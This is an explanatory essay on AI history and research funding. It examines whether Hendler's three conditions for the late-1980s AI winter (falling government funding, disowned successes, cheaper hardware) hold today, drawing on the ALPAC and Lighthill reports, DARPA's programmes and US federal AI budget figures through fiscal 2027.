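# Are the Conditions Behind Past AI Winters Present Today, and How Hard Is It to Tell?

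## What is an AI winter, and which three conditions are said to have caused one?

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply and stay low. Definitions in the literature usually include both declines. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022), a review of the decade in which the current boom took hold, defines winters as periods of disillusionment and scarce research funding.

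An AI winter is the downturn that follows a boom in AI. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the cycle: apparent breakthroughs lead researchers to predict rapid progress, governments and companies invest heavily, progress stalls, and the enthusiasm, funding and jobs dry up. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator adds that commercial potential drives the booms, while the busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment.

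Most chronologies count two winters. With the dates up to 1987 from *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018), the history of the field runs roughly like this:

- 1956 to 1974: The field starts work under a name that John McCarthy coined for it, and its founders predict rapid progress on many fronts. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, pays for much of the American work.
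- 1974 to 1980: DARPA and the British government cut their support. Many authors call these years the first AI winter, though it is disputed whether they were one.
- 1980 to 1987: Companies take up expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Japan sets aside money for its Fifth Generation computer project in 1981, and DARPA answers in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative.
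- From 1987: The expert-system business shrinks, DARPA turns to other kinds of computing, and the late-1980s winter sets in.
- 2010s to the present: Neural networks, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, bring the money and attention back. Large language models (LLMs), very large neural networks trained on text, now dominate the boom.

Nobody seriously doubts that the late-1980s winter happened, but sources disagree about when it ended. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates its end to 1993. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), calls it a two-decade slump. He points out that by 2010, mentions of AI in a large body of English text had fallen to less than a third of their peak and were still falling. He adds that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, between 1995 and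 2010. He also warns that the pattern may be Anglo-American, since AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

People also had trouble recognizing the winter while it was happening. According to an archived version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, Raj Reddy suggested in his 1988 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that the "mythical AI winter" might already have turned into spring. The winter is usually said to have begun about a year earlier.

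### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A medical rule might be "if the patient has these symptoms and the blood culture contains that organism, suspect this infection." A separate program, the inference engine, chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. According to Haigh, a "knowledge engineer" built these systems by interviewing experts, drafting rules, running them on test cases, tracing each mistake back through the rules that led to it, and asking the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built one system to work out the structure of chemical compounds and another to diagnose blood infections. Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

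XCON was the commercial showpiece for expert systems, and nearly every textbook treatment of them relied on this one example. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a configuration that the factory could build, at first with 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but that figure needs some caution because the archived *AI winter* gives $40 million over six years for XCON alone.

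A Lisp machine was an expensive workstation with a processor designed to run Lisp, then the main language of AI research. Ordinary computers around 1980 ran large Lisp programs slowly, so laboratories and corporate AI groups had a reason to buy special hardware. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that sold these machines, came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work.

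### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" dates from the height of the expert-systems boom. Haigh writes that by AAAI's 1984 meeting in Austin, Texas, the conference was starting to feel like a trade show. One session at the meeting was titled "The Dark Ages of AI", and AI Magazine printed the discussion in 1985.

That record, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), begins with a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, described this unease and sketched a worst case for the next five years. (John McDermott, who designed XCON, was also on the panel.) In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its self-driving vehicles "fail to roll". The Japanese government gets out of computing, every startup fails, the large companies lose interest, and nobody can get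 funding for anything connected with AI. Researchers rush to rename their projects.

McDermott said that some people called this condition the "AI Winter", so the phrase was already in circulation. It was modelled on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

He did not think the scenario likely, nor even a milder version of it, and the panel was divided:

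- Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about big business. Large firms were staffing AI groups with people who had often done little more than read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and government support would suffer.
- Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among machine makers and expert-system companies but thought that government would sustain its funding. He put the chance of a repeat of DARPA's 1970s cut to speech research at nil.
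- B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University foresaw an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.
- John McDermott doubted the mechanism itself. People with inflated expectations, he argued, would simply become better informed, and he saw no clear reason why they would stop paying for research.

Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about his own agency, DARPA. According to Haigh, DARPA abandoned the autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and then redirected its computing research towards high-performance numerical work. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed, so disappointment with AI was not the only reason the funding shifted.

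Secondary accounts of the session are unreliable. The archived *AI winter* reports that Schank and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, warned business leaders at the meeting. It also describes a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. But Minsky was not on the panel, and Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and said the danger ran through corporate boardrooms. On Schank's account, failed corporate projects would be a much better warning sign than gloomy newspaper coverage.

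### Hendler's three conditions

In 1999, James Hendler, a computer scientist who had managed a research programme at DARPA, co-wrote an article for the AAAI newsletter announcing that spring had arrived for AI. He was less sure by 2008, when he asked in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (Hendler, 2008), an editorial in IEEE Intelligent Systems, whether the field was headed for another slump and answered, "Not if we take action now." His argument rested on an explanation of the 1980s winter that Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises as three conditions occurring together.

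The first condition is a fall in government funding. In the 1970s the United States, which dominated AI research at the time, cut its spending on the field. Hendler argued that the damage came five to ten years later because already approved projects ran their course. To explain the cuts, he quoted a 1973 British report in which James Lighthill judged that AI's discoveries had nowhere produced the major impact once promised.

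The delay does not quite match the dates. Cuts made in 1974 would begin to hurt between 1979 and 1984, when expert systems were booming, but the slump started in 1987. The archived *AI winter* reports a further step in Hendler's argument that may explain the difference. Basic research feeds applied research, which feeds products, so a shortage of basic research takes time to reach the market. On this view, the companies of the 1980s were relying on older ideas. By the end of the decade they needed new ones to cure the brittleness of expert systems, their tendency to make grotesque mistakes on unusual inputs, but research had none ready. This is a strong claim because it implies that better-funded research in the 1970s would have produced the cure, and many people thought then, and still think, that the brittleness was built into the approach.

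The next condition is declining recognition of the field's successes. Expert systems worked in industry, yet AI researchers "disowned" them, in Hendler's word, and favoured topics on which the field had made less progress. Wilson does not explain how this does harm, but presumably funders who don't credit the field with its working products see mainly its unsolved problems.

The 1984 panel offers a good example of disowning. Schank told the audience that companies were building "derivatives" of AI, useful software that nobody should confuse with real AI. When an audience member from a Fortune 50 company mentioned its four-person AI group, Schank said he would be more comfortable calling them smart programmers working on hard problems. The audience member replied that the company was already trying to drop the term "AI". A lot of money was still coming into AI at the time, so disowning cannot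 have been enough to stop the funding, at least not quickly.

The remaining condition is that hardware rapidly became cheaper and more widely owned, which is surprising because cheap computers should help AI research. In Wilson's summary the harm was social, because the change upset the existing power structures within research. The archived *AI winter* gives a more commercial account, in which the makers of Lisp machines failed to adapt as simpler products took their market. The first account concerns established laboratories and the second a small industry, so where to look for the same condition today depends on which one Hendler meant.

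Wilson's summary uses the word "confluence", which could mean that the winter required all three conditions at once or that each one merely added to the risk. If all three were required, the clear absence of any one now would rule out a repeat by the same route, but if each merely adds to the risk, a single one would be cause for some worry.

According to the archived *AI winter*, Hendler used his own list in 2008 to warn of a new winter in the 2010s. He saw public money in the United States and the European Union moving from basic research towards applications and joint work with established sciences such as bioinformatics, and he thought this resembled the run-up to the 1980s winter. The 2010s brought the neural-network boom instead, but this does not count for much against his theory, because he issued the warning in the hope of proving it wrong. On this account, he was worried about where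 the money went, and a government can shift its spending towards applications without reducing the total. He therefore seems to have been interpreting "falling government funding" rather loosely even then.

### Wilson's remark, and a list built on one case

Shomir Wilson of Pennsylvania State University wrote his paper to advise researchers in natural language processing (NLP) on how to talk to journalists, not to forecast a winter. NLP is the branch of computing that deals with human language and that produced LLMs. Wilson discusses three difficulties: words such as "understand" that suggest a mind, expectations that the technology cannot meet, and ethical failures. He mentions the AI winters in discussing expectations, as examples of what a field loses when public interest collapses.

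After summarising Hendler, Wilson writes that the conditions "require some subjectivity to assess", so it is difficult to say firmly whether they exist now or will appear soon. He does not say which condition is hardest to judge or where the subjectivity enters, and he does not try to measure any of them. His advice does not depend on whether the conditions are present. He recommends that researchers set realistic expectations, because the drawbacks of doing so are small compared with those of a sudden collapse of interest. He also recommends that they claim credit for successes that the public no longer connects with NLP, such as early search engines, spam detection and the scanning that made old printed texts searchable.

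So the remark is an aside, though a plausible one. To decide whether government funding is falling, for example, someone has to choose a country, an agency and a starting year, and decide whether a shift towards applications counts. The list is one experienced researcher's diagnosis, written about twenty years after the event, and Wilson marks its source, Hendler's editorial, with an asterisk to show that it is not known to have been peer reviewed.

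This diagnosis also covers only one winter. *A brief history of AI* (2021), a critical review, gives different causes for the 1970s downturn. Early systems tried to imitate human thinking. Researchers failed to see how complex their problems were, and they assumed that faster hardware and more memory would let methods that worked on toy problems solve real ones. A proof that the simplest neural networks could not compute certain elementary functions also helped bring about cuts in neural network research. These causes do not include disowned successes or cheap computers, and the market in Lisp machines had not yet developed.

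Hendler treats the funding cuts of the 1970s as a cause of the later slump. Other authors treat the same cuts as the core of an earlier winter, while Haigh denies that there was an earlier winter. Speaking of the conditions behind "past AI winters", in the plural, therefore stretches Hendler's explanation beyond the case he built it for. Only the cuts in government funding appear in the accounts of both decades.

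## Did cuts in government funding cause the earlier slumps?

Governments withdrew money from AI, or from a closely related field, at least four times between the 1960s and the 1980s. American agencies stopped funding machine translation in the 1960s. Britain used a critical 1973 report to justify cutting its support for AI, and in the same year the US Congress barred ARPA (later DARPA) from funding research without a military purpose. DARPA spent heavily on AI from 1983 but cut back after 1987.

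A funding cut can accompany a slump without causing it, because disappointing research drives away both sponsors and researchers. The order of events and the sponsors' motives therefore matter as much as the size of the cut.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

For about a decade, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for research on translating foreign text, mostly Russian, by computer. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), puts the three agencies' spending at $19.8 million: $11.9 million from Defense, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA.

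The committee judged machine translation by its practical use, and the results were poor:

- About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service, which did not have a single request for a full-time translator.
- The Air Force's machine translations, corrected by human editors, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Human translators on contract charged $33.
- People who read uncorrected machine output in physics were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

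The ALPAC committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that its report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. In another history, *Machine Translation*, he says that it ended most funding "for the next decade", so even one historian's estimates of how long the cuts lasted differ by a factor of two.

Hutchins also thinks that people can exaggerate the report's impact. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised by name, had received no money since 1963. Projects at three other universities had ended by 1964. The committee's figures show Air Force support falling from $2.0 million in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, the year before publication, although this budget had swung widely before. Other projects continued for years after the report, until 1972 at Wayne State University and 1975 at the University of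 Texas. Sponsors seem to have started withdrawing before the committee advised it, and some took years to finish.

The committee also did not want the money to disappear. After a second committee reviewed the report, some feared that sponsors who read it in isolation would also stop supporting computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. The chairman, John Pierce, was asked to state what that field needed. He recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for research, with the NSF as the most reasonable government source. That is more than the roughly $2 million a year that the government had been spending on machine translation and related work. Hutchins puts spending on machine translation itself at $12 to $13 million for the whole period, less than the official total, which includes computer equipment and some linguistics that had little to do with translation.

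The cut of the 1960s hit machine translation hard, but other areas of AI kept growing. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009), a history of AI and its relations with research on human-computer interaction, gives budget figures for Project MAC, the ARPA-funded computing project at MIT that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. In 2009 dollars, the budget rose from $14 million in 1963 to over $20 million a year in the late 1960s. Not all of this went to AI, but it shows that ARPA did not take ALPAC's verdict as a reason to stop funding the field.

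### The Lighthill report and Edinburgh

The British cut is more famous, but its origins are less clear. The Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of science in British universities, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and he charged for thirty-nine days at £12.60 a day. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the SRC wanted help deciding on requests for AI money. Lighthill (1972) presents *Artificial Intelligence* as an independent report on how the field looked to a lay person after two months with its literature.

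Lighthill's report was less independent than it appeared. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the SRC steered him at the start. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls this "quite a strong steer" and mentions the SRC's concerns about cost. Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. If Haigh is right, the SRC had decided on the cut before Lighthill wrote the report.

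Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of practical automation (category A) and of computer models of the brain and nervous system (category C). He criticized category B, the work on robots and general intelligence that was meant to bridge the other two. He argued that it had failed, partly because of the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with every step, so a faster computer soon loses its advantage. Agar traces the argument to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. An AI programme justified by its distant goals was always going to do badly by that standard.

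*Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), published by the SRC, contains Lighthill's report and comments by four other scientists. One of the four, Roger Needham, basically agreed with Lighthill. Michie disagreed, and still complained in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. McCarthy, who was in the United States and had no British grant at stake, said that most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately" if they took his three categories seriously.

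Figures for how much Britain then cut are hard to find. Grudin writes that British funding "all but vanished". In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed nearly the opposite, that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines. Lighthill was defending his own work, so his claim should not count for much. But a review by Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer that same year recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the group had survived but was short of resources. On this evidence, funding for British AI was squeezed, but the field did not come close to disappearing.

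### ARPA's new terms, and why AI was so exposed

Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have set off an international collapse. The American cuts came about instead because many people worried during the Vietnam War that the military was gaining too much power over university research. In 1973 Congress responded with a law that prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs, and the agency added "Defense" to its name. Responsibility for basic research began to shift to the NSF, and DARPA attached more conditions to its money.

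The archived *AI winter* dates DARPA's cutbacks in academic AI to 1973 and 1974. DARPA ended its large programme on speech understanding in 1975. Grudin says ARPA retreated because its AI projects had not been nearly as successful as its investments in computer networks and in time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. His explanation is compatible with Haigh's, but a law aimed at the military's role in universities would have hurt AI however well the research was going, whereas a disappointed sponsor is reacting to the research itself.

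AI had few defences against either kind of decision. Haigh reports that ARPA was said to spend more on AI than the rest of the world put together, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford. ARPA awarded it without formal competitive review or requiring specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had been on the MIT faculty, and he later returned there to run Project MAC before going back to ARPA for a second term. This arrangement suited the laboratories but gave them little practice in finding other sponsors. Other sponsors were also scarce, since the NSF made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s.

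AI research was also expensive because it relied on large computers, so a group that lost its sponsor could not simply carry on at lower cost. In its first few decades AI produced no technology with clear commercial potential, which Haigh thinks was perhaps its most important weakness. Researchers therefore had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. In 1960, for instance, Herbert Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation. Promises like this helped to win funding, but they also made it easy for sponsors to call the work a failure.

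### Was there a slump in the 1970s?

Haigh accepts that the cuts happened. He denies that they amounted to a winter, and he has two sets of data.

SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the years usually described as the darkest of the first winter, it had 3,500. General growth in computing cannot explain this, because the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. By then, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

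In Google's Ngram data, which track how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English text, "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. Other evidence also suggests that interest in the field was growing. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded their own national association in 1979. Haigh suspects that the idea of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history.

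These figures make it very hard to claim that interest in AI collapsed, but they are much weaker evidence about funding. Joining an interest group costs little, and the number of potential members was growing fast. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 a decade earlier. SIGART could have filled up with students and programmers from other fields while the leading laboratories were laying people off. The big contracts had only ever gone to a few institutions, and Haigh himself grants that people at those "highly visible sites" may have suffered.

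The Ngram data are an even weaker guide to funding. By Haigh's own account, the phrase stopped becoming more common for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period when ARPA was increasing its support for AI and which most histories treat as a golden age. Growing use of the phrase therefore doesn't rule out a fall in funding.

Some researchers did lose funding. Peter Hart worked on a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) until its ARPA funding ended. He then moved into expert systems, built one for geologists, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and co-founded a startup in 1983. Grudin, who had worked alongside AI researchers at several companies and universities, describes an AI winter of almost a decade in which research on human-computer interaction flourished. He links the two because the fields competed for the same resources.

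In the United States in the 1970s, the best-known AI laboratories seem to have gone through a funding squeeze while the wider field kept growing. The American evidence therefore supports only half of the definition of a winter, the fall in money, and even for that half neither Haigh nor Grudin uses yearly figures for total spending on AI by all sponsors. Such figures would do more to settle the dispute than additional membership lists. The gloomy account of the decade may have survived because, as Haigh suggests, the researchers who lost money were the ones most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs.

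### The money of 1983 and the retreat of 1987

Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project led governments to resume funding AI, with far more money than they had cut. Grudin gives the sums in 2009 dollars. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, reached $400 million a year in 1988, about twenty times Project MAC's budget in the late 1960s. Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT programme started in 1984 and spent over $200 million a year on AI.

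DARPA sold Strategic Computing to Congress by promising three military products: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. According to Haigh, the plan assumed that existing methods in expert systems, language understanding and computer vision were ready for large-scale use and only needed better hardware. Much of the programme therefore went into microelectronics and massively parallel computers.

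This helps to reconcile two accounts of 1988. Grudin says the programme's budget rose to $400 million that year, while the archived *AI winter* says DARPA cancelled new AI spending under the programme. The total could stay high because existing projects still needed funding and the hardware research continued. Someone who looked only at the total would have missed the cut in new AI spending.

DARPA's retreat came too late to have started the winter. It gave up the land vehicle at the end of 1987, when the market for Lisp machines was already collapsing and commercial expert systems were in trouble. Senator treats cuts in research funding as following a commercial bust, and the order of events in 1987 fits that view well. The cuts could still have made the winter deeper and longer, because a research group that loses its main sponsor as well as its customers has little money to keep going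 until the customers return.

### Testing the five-to-ten-year delay

Hendler avoids this timing problem by looking back to the cuts of the 1970s and their delayed effects. The table shows when each change in funding would have an effect if his delay of five to ten years held.

| Change in funding | Five to ten years later | What was happening then |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's cutbacks, 1973–74 | 1978–84 | The end of the 1970s downturn, then a boom |
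| End of the speech programme, 1975 | 1980–85 | A boom throughout |
| A cut in 1978 or 1979, if there was one | 1983–89 | A boom until 1987, then the winter |
| New money from 1983 | 1988–93 | The winter |

The timing of the documented cuts does not match the winter that began in 1987. If cuts take five to ten years to do harm, the cuts responsible would have come between 1977 and 1982. Histories of the period record no new round of cuts in those years, although Grudin says the lean years lasted into the early 1980s.

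A defender of Hendler could therefore say that the damage came from the whole shortage rather than its start. If money was short from 1974 to 1982 and the harm took five to ten years to appear, it could appear in any year from 1979 to 1992. That range includes the start of the winter, but also the whole expert-systems boom. Because this explanation allows for a slump in any of those fourteen years, a slump in one of them is only weak evidence for it.

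The new funding of 1983 complicates Hendler's argument. If cuts take five to ten years to harm a field, new money should presumably take about as long to help it. The benefits of Strategic Computing, Alvey and ESPRIT should therefore have arrived between 1988 and 1993, but those were winter years. A defender of Hendler could reasonably reply that much of the new money paid for applications. DARPA assumed that the basic methods were ready, so its programme did little to produce new ones. If products eventually depend on basic research, a government could spend $400 million a year and still let the supply of new ideas shrink.

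This reply preserves the theory by narrowing the condition to a fall in government funding for basic research. Total budgets would then be nearly useless as a warning sign, and someone would have to separate basic from applied research within each programme. The two are often hard to distinguish in AI. For example, XCON, the showpiece expert system of the boom, was written in a specialised programming language that researchers had developed with DARPA funding.

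XCON and Hart's career suggest that the effects of the 1970s cuts were more mixed than Hendler describes. DARPA still funded some work in the field, and some of that work reached the market quickly. Its cuts also pushed at least one prominent researcher, Hart, out of robotics and into the kind of work that companies wanted. Two examples cannot establish a general pattern, but they show how a cut in one area could have contributed to the boom as well as the bust.

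### Evidence from other countries

Comparing countries is a natural way to separate the effect of funding from the effect of disappointing technology, since researchers everywhere were using much the same methods. The best case is machine translation, where Hutchins writes that research on language technology continued to progress in Europe and Japan while American funding was scarce. The American government took about two decades to start correcting the imbalance. The technical obstacles were no lower in Europe or Japan, so the withdrawal of American money probably explains a good part of why American research lagged.

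In South Korea, Haigh's counterexample for the late 1980s, AI funding and publications rose together, which fits the idea that research rises and falls with funding. The example is weak evidence on its own. Haigh gives it one sentence, based on a 2018 article by Y. Shin about Korean research and Hangul, the Korean alphabet. A growing economy could also have raised both funding and publications. Still, if the failure of expert systems had been enough to cause a slump in AI research everywhere, research in South Korea should have slumped too.

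### How strong is the causal claim?

The case that funding cuts caused a slump is strongest for machine translation in the United States. Three agencies paid for the research, and all took advice from the same committee. After they withdrew, the field shrank there while it advanced in other countries. Even in this case, poor results led to the cuts, so the cuts were only an intermediate cause of the slump.

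The 1973 law comes closest to a fair test of whether cuts in government funding alone could cause a slump across AI, because Congress was worried about the military's influence on universities, not the quality of AI research. After the law passed, the number of people interested in AI almost tripled in five years, and an industry had appeared by the early 1980s. This counts against the idea that cuts alone were enough. The test is imperfect, though, since DARPA was also disappointed with some of its AI projects and nobody knows how much of the lost money other sponsors replaced.

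The claim that the cuts of the 1970s caused the winter of the late 1980s is weak. It holds only if the delay was longer than Hendler allowed or the funding that mattered was of a narrower kind than his condition describes, and no evidence from the period shows that any particular missing research would have saved the expert-systems companies. It is plausible, though, that DARPA's retreat after 1987 prolonged a slump that had begun in the market. If so, a fall in government funding is dangerous mainly when a field has few other sponsors, as AI did for most of its first three decades.

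## Is government funding for AI research falling now?

The US government has not yet cut its research agencies' budgets by much, although the president has requested deep cuts two years in a row. Congress rejected most of the first year's cuts and had not settled the second year's by mid-November 2026. The share of this money that goes to AI is harder to determine because the latest federal tables for fiscal 2026 list the amounts the president requested rather than those Congress enacted.

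The American fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. Congress then passes appropriations, the laws that set how much each agency may spend. Headlines about cuts to science often refer to the request.

### The National Science Foundation

NSF funds university research in most fields of science. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives the requests and appropriations up to fiscal 2026:

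| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $11.35 billion | $9.06 billion |
| 2025 | $10.18 billion | $8.83 billion |
| 2026 | $3.90 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion, plus $900 million for an Antarctic research ship | House committee $7.0 billion, Senate committee $8.8 billion |

Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, the president's request for NSF fell by 62 percent, while its appropriation fell by less than 1 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress gave all five research agencies covered in the report more than the president had requested for 2026.

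The House and Senate disagree about NSF's 2027 budget. The House committee's figures, tabulated in May by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026), add up to a 20 percent cut. NSF's main research account appears to lose only 10 percent, but the committee lists no separate money for education, which had $938 million in 2026. If the research account has to cover education too, as the president proposed, combined funding for the two falls by about a fifth. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* on 13 November that Senate appropriators wanted a modest increase instead. Temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

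Even the small drop in 2026 depends on the baseline. The 2025 figure leaves out $234 million for construction, which Congress had labelled as emergency money. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* reports that President Trump cancelled it on the grounds that the need was not an emergency. The 2026 budget is 3.4 percent below what Congress tried to give NSF in 2025, and less than half of the $17.8 billion that a 2022 law authorised for 2026.

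An appropriation also doesn't guarantee that researchers get the money. Riddle (2026), in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*, reported for NPR that programmes cut in 2025 would not necessarily come back once Congress restored the budgets. In April 2026 a coalition of scientific societies and universities, CNSF (2026), asked Congress to check that NSF spent its 2026 funds as directed. The federal AI totals don't show whether researchers received the money, because they record what Congress made available. If an agency cancelled an AI grant in 2025, its budget for that year still includes the money. The omission of delays and cancellations is probably the biggest weakness of the official figures at the moment.

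### The federal total for AI research

The best attempt at a government-wide figure comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme, which coordinates federal computing research. In May 2026 NITRD (2026) published AI spending by agency in two parts: "core" projects, which are mainly about AI, and the AI portion of projects that are mainly about something else. Adding the two parts gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

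| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 | −41% |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 | −42% |
| Department of Energy | 468 | 646 | 531 | −18% |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 | −25% |
| Rest of the Pentagon | 483 | 531 | 394 | −26% |
| All other agencies | 543 | 536 | 391 | −27% |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% |

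Federal funding for AI research rose by 7 percent in 2025, and the president then proposed to cut it by a third. Part of the 2025 rise came from one-off money, including $100 million at the Pentagon.

The size of the proposed cut is surprising because the administration had presented AI as a protected priority. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the 2026 request would keep funding for AI and quantum initiatives at the previous year's level. That may have been true of particular programmes, but it does not match NITRD's totals.

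NITRD gives two reasons for the drop. Agencies tend to spend more on high-priority research than they request, and they are looking for savings. But NIH and NSF account for nearly two-thirds of the proposed fall, and the president wanted to shrink both agencies drastically. This suggests that, as with the 1973 law on military research, AI would have lost money because of a dispute about who should fund science and how much, regardless of what officials thought of AI.

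Congress gave the agencies far more than the president requested, so actual AI spending in 2026 was probably much closer to the 2025 level. An analysis by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, cited in Higher Ed Dive's *Senate advances bills rejecting Trump's efforts to slash research funding*, put all federal research funding at $188.3 billion under the Senate's bills for 2026, 3.6 percent below 2025. If AI kept its share of about 2.1 percent, it received roughly $4.0 billion. If agencies moved money towards AI, as the White House wanted, AI funding could have matched or exceeded the 2025 level.

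### Grants, missions, computers and purchases

"Government funding" can refer to several kinds of spending, and they are not moving together.

Basic research grants are the most exposed to cuts. NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in 2025, and the request for 2027 is $655 million. The directorate that funds computer science would lose 63 percent of its funding. Under this request, NSF expects that it could fund only 7 percent of research grant proposals, down from 18 percent in 2025. Congress may well reject such cuts again. NSF's total appropriations have fallen slightly since 2024.

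Mission programmes fund research that serves an agency's own goals, such as defence or energy. As with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1988, DARPA's total hides a cut in AI. Its 2026 budget request would cut core AI research by 25 percent while raising total computing research by 8 percent. The total would rise because electronics research would grow from $731 million to $1.0 billion.

It is harder to tell whether AI funding is falling at the Department of Energy. Its AI spending rose by 38 percent in 2025, before the proposed cut. The department has since become the centre of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to use AI for scientific discovery. A House committee supported the mission but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure, according to AGU (2026). The summer newsletter of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that more awards would follow in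 the autumn and that universities could now join the mission's consortium. The department's AI funding through the mission therefore looks likely to grow, but without a clear budget it is impossible to say by how much.

Smaller mission programmes would also gain under the 2027 request. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would raise spending at its AI centre, CAISI, from $11 million to $28 million, while its laboratory programmes as a whole would shrink by about 14 percent.

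The budget requests would shift public computing from universities to national laboratories. In the 2026 request, money for high-performance computing systems and their applications falls by 80 percent at NSF but by only 4 percent at the Department of Energy, which already had by far the largest share. Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the 2027 request adds $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two of the department's laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. NSF would still get $81 million to continue building its own large facility. Researchers at national laboratories could soon have much better equipment, while university researchers might find it harder to get computer time.

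NITRD's count covers research and development, so it excludes purchases of AI products, such as a department's access to a chatbot. The largest buyer could be the Pentagon, whose budget would rise by 42 percent to $1.5 trillion in the 2027 request. In April, though, Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not yet released detailed documents. Purchases may help AI companies a great deal, but they don't replace research grants, because a government can buy a finished product without funding new research.

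Whether Hendler's condition is present seems to depend on which of these kinds he meant. In 2008 he feared that joint work with other sciences would draw money away from basic AI research, and the Genesis Mission is joint work of this sort. In its request, NSF says it will pay for AI-run experiments and very large scientific datasets as part of the mission. On the looser reading, his condition could be developing even if total spending on AI rises.

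### Does inflation or a different denominator change the answer?

The next table shows the federal AI total from NITRD in three ways, with NSF's own AI budget for comparison. The 3 percent annual inflation rate is an illustrative assumption.

| Measure | Federal AI research, 2025 to 2026 request | NSF's AI spending, 2025 to 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Current dollars | $4.19 billion to $2.82 billion (−33%) | $965 million to $655 million (−32%) |
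| After inflation, in 2025 dollars | $4.19 billion to $2.74 billion (−35%) | $965 million to $618 million (−36%) |
| Share of a wider budget | 2.1% to 1.8% of all federal research | 10.9% to 16.5% of NSF's budget |

The federal total falls by every measure. The proposed cut is so large that inflation over a year or two barely matters. The share is approximate because the American Association for the Advancement of Science and NITRD count research differently.

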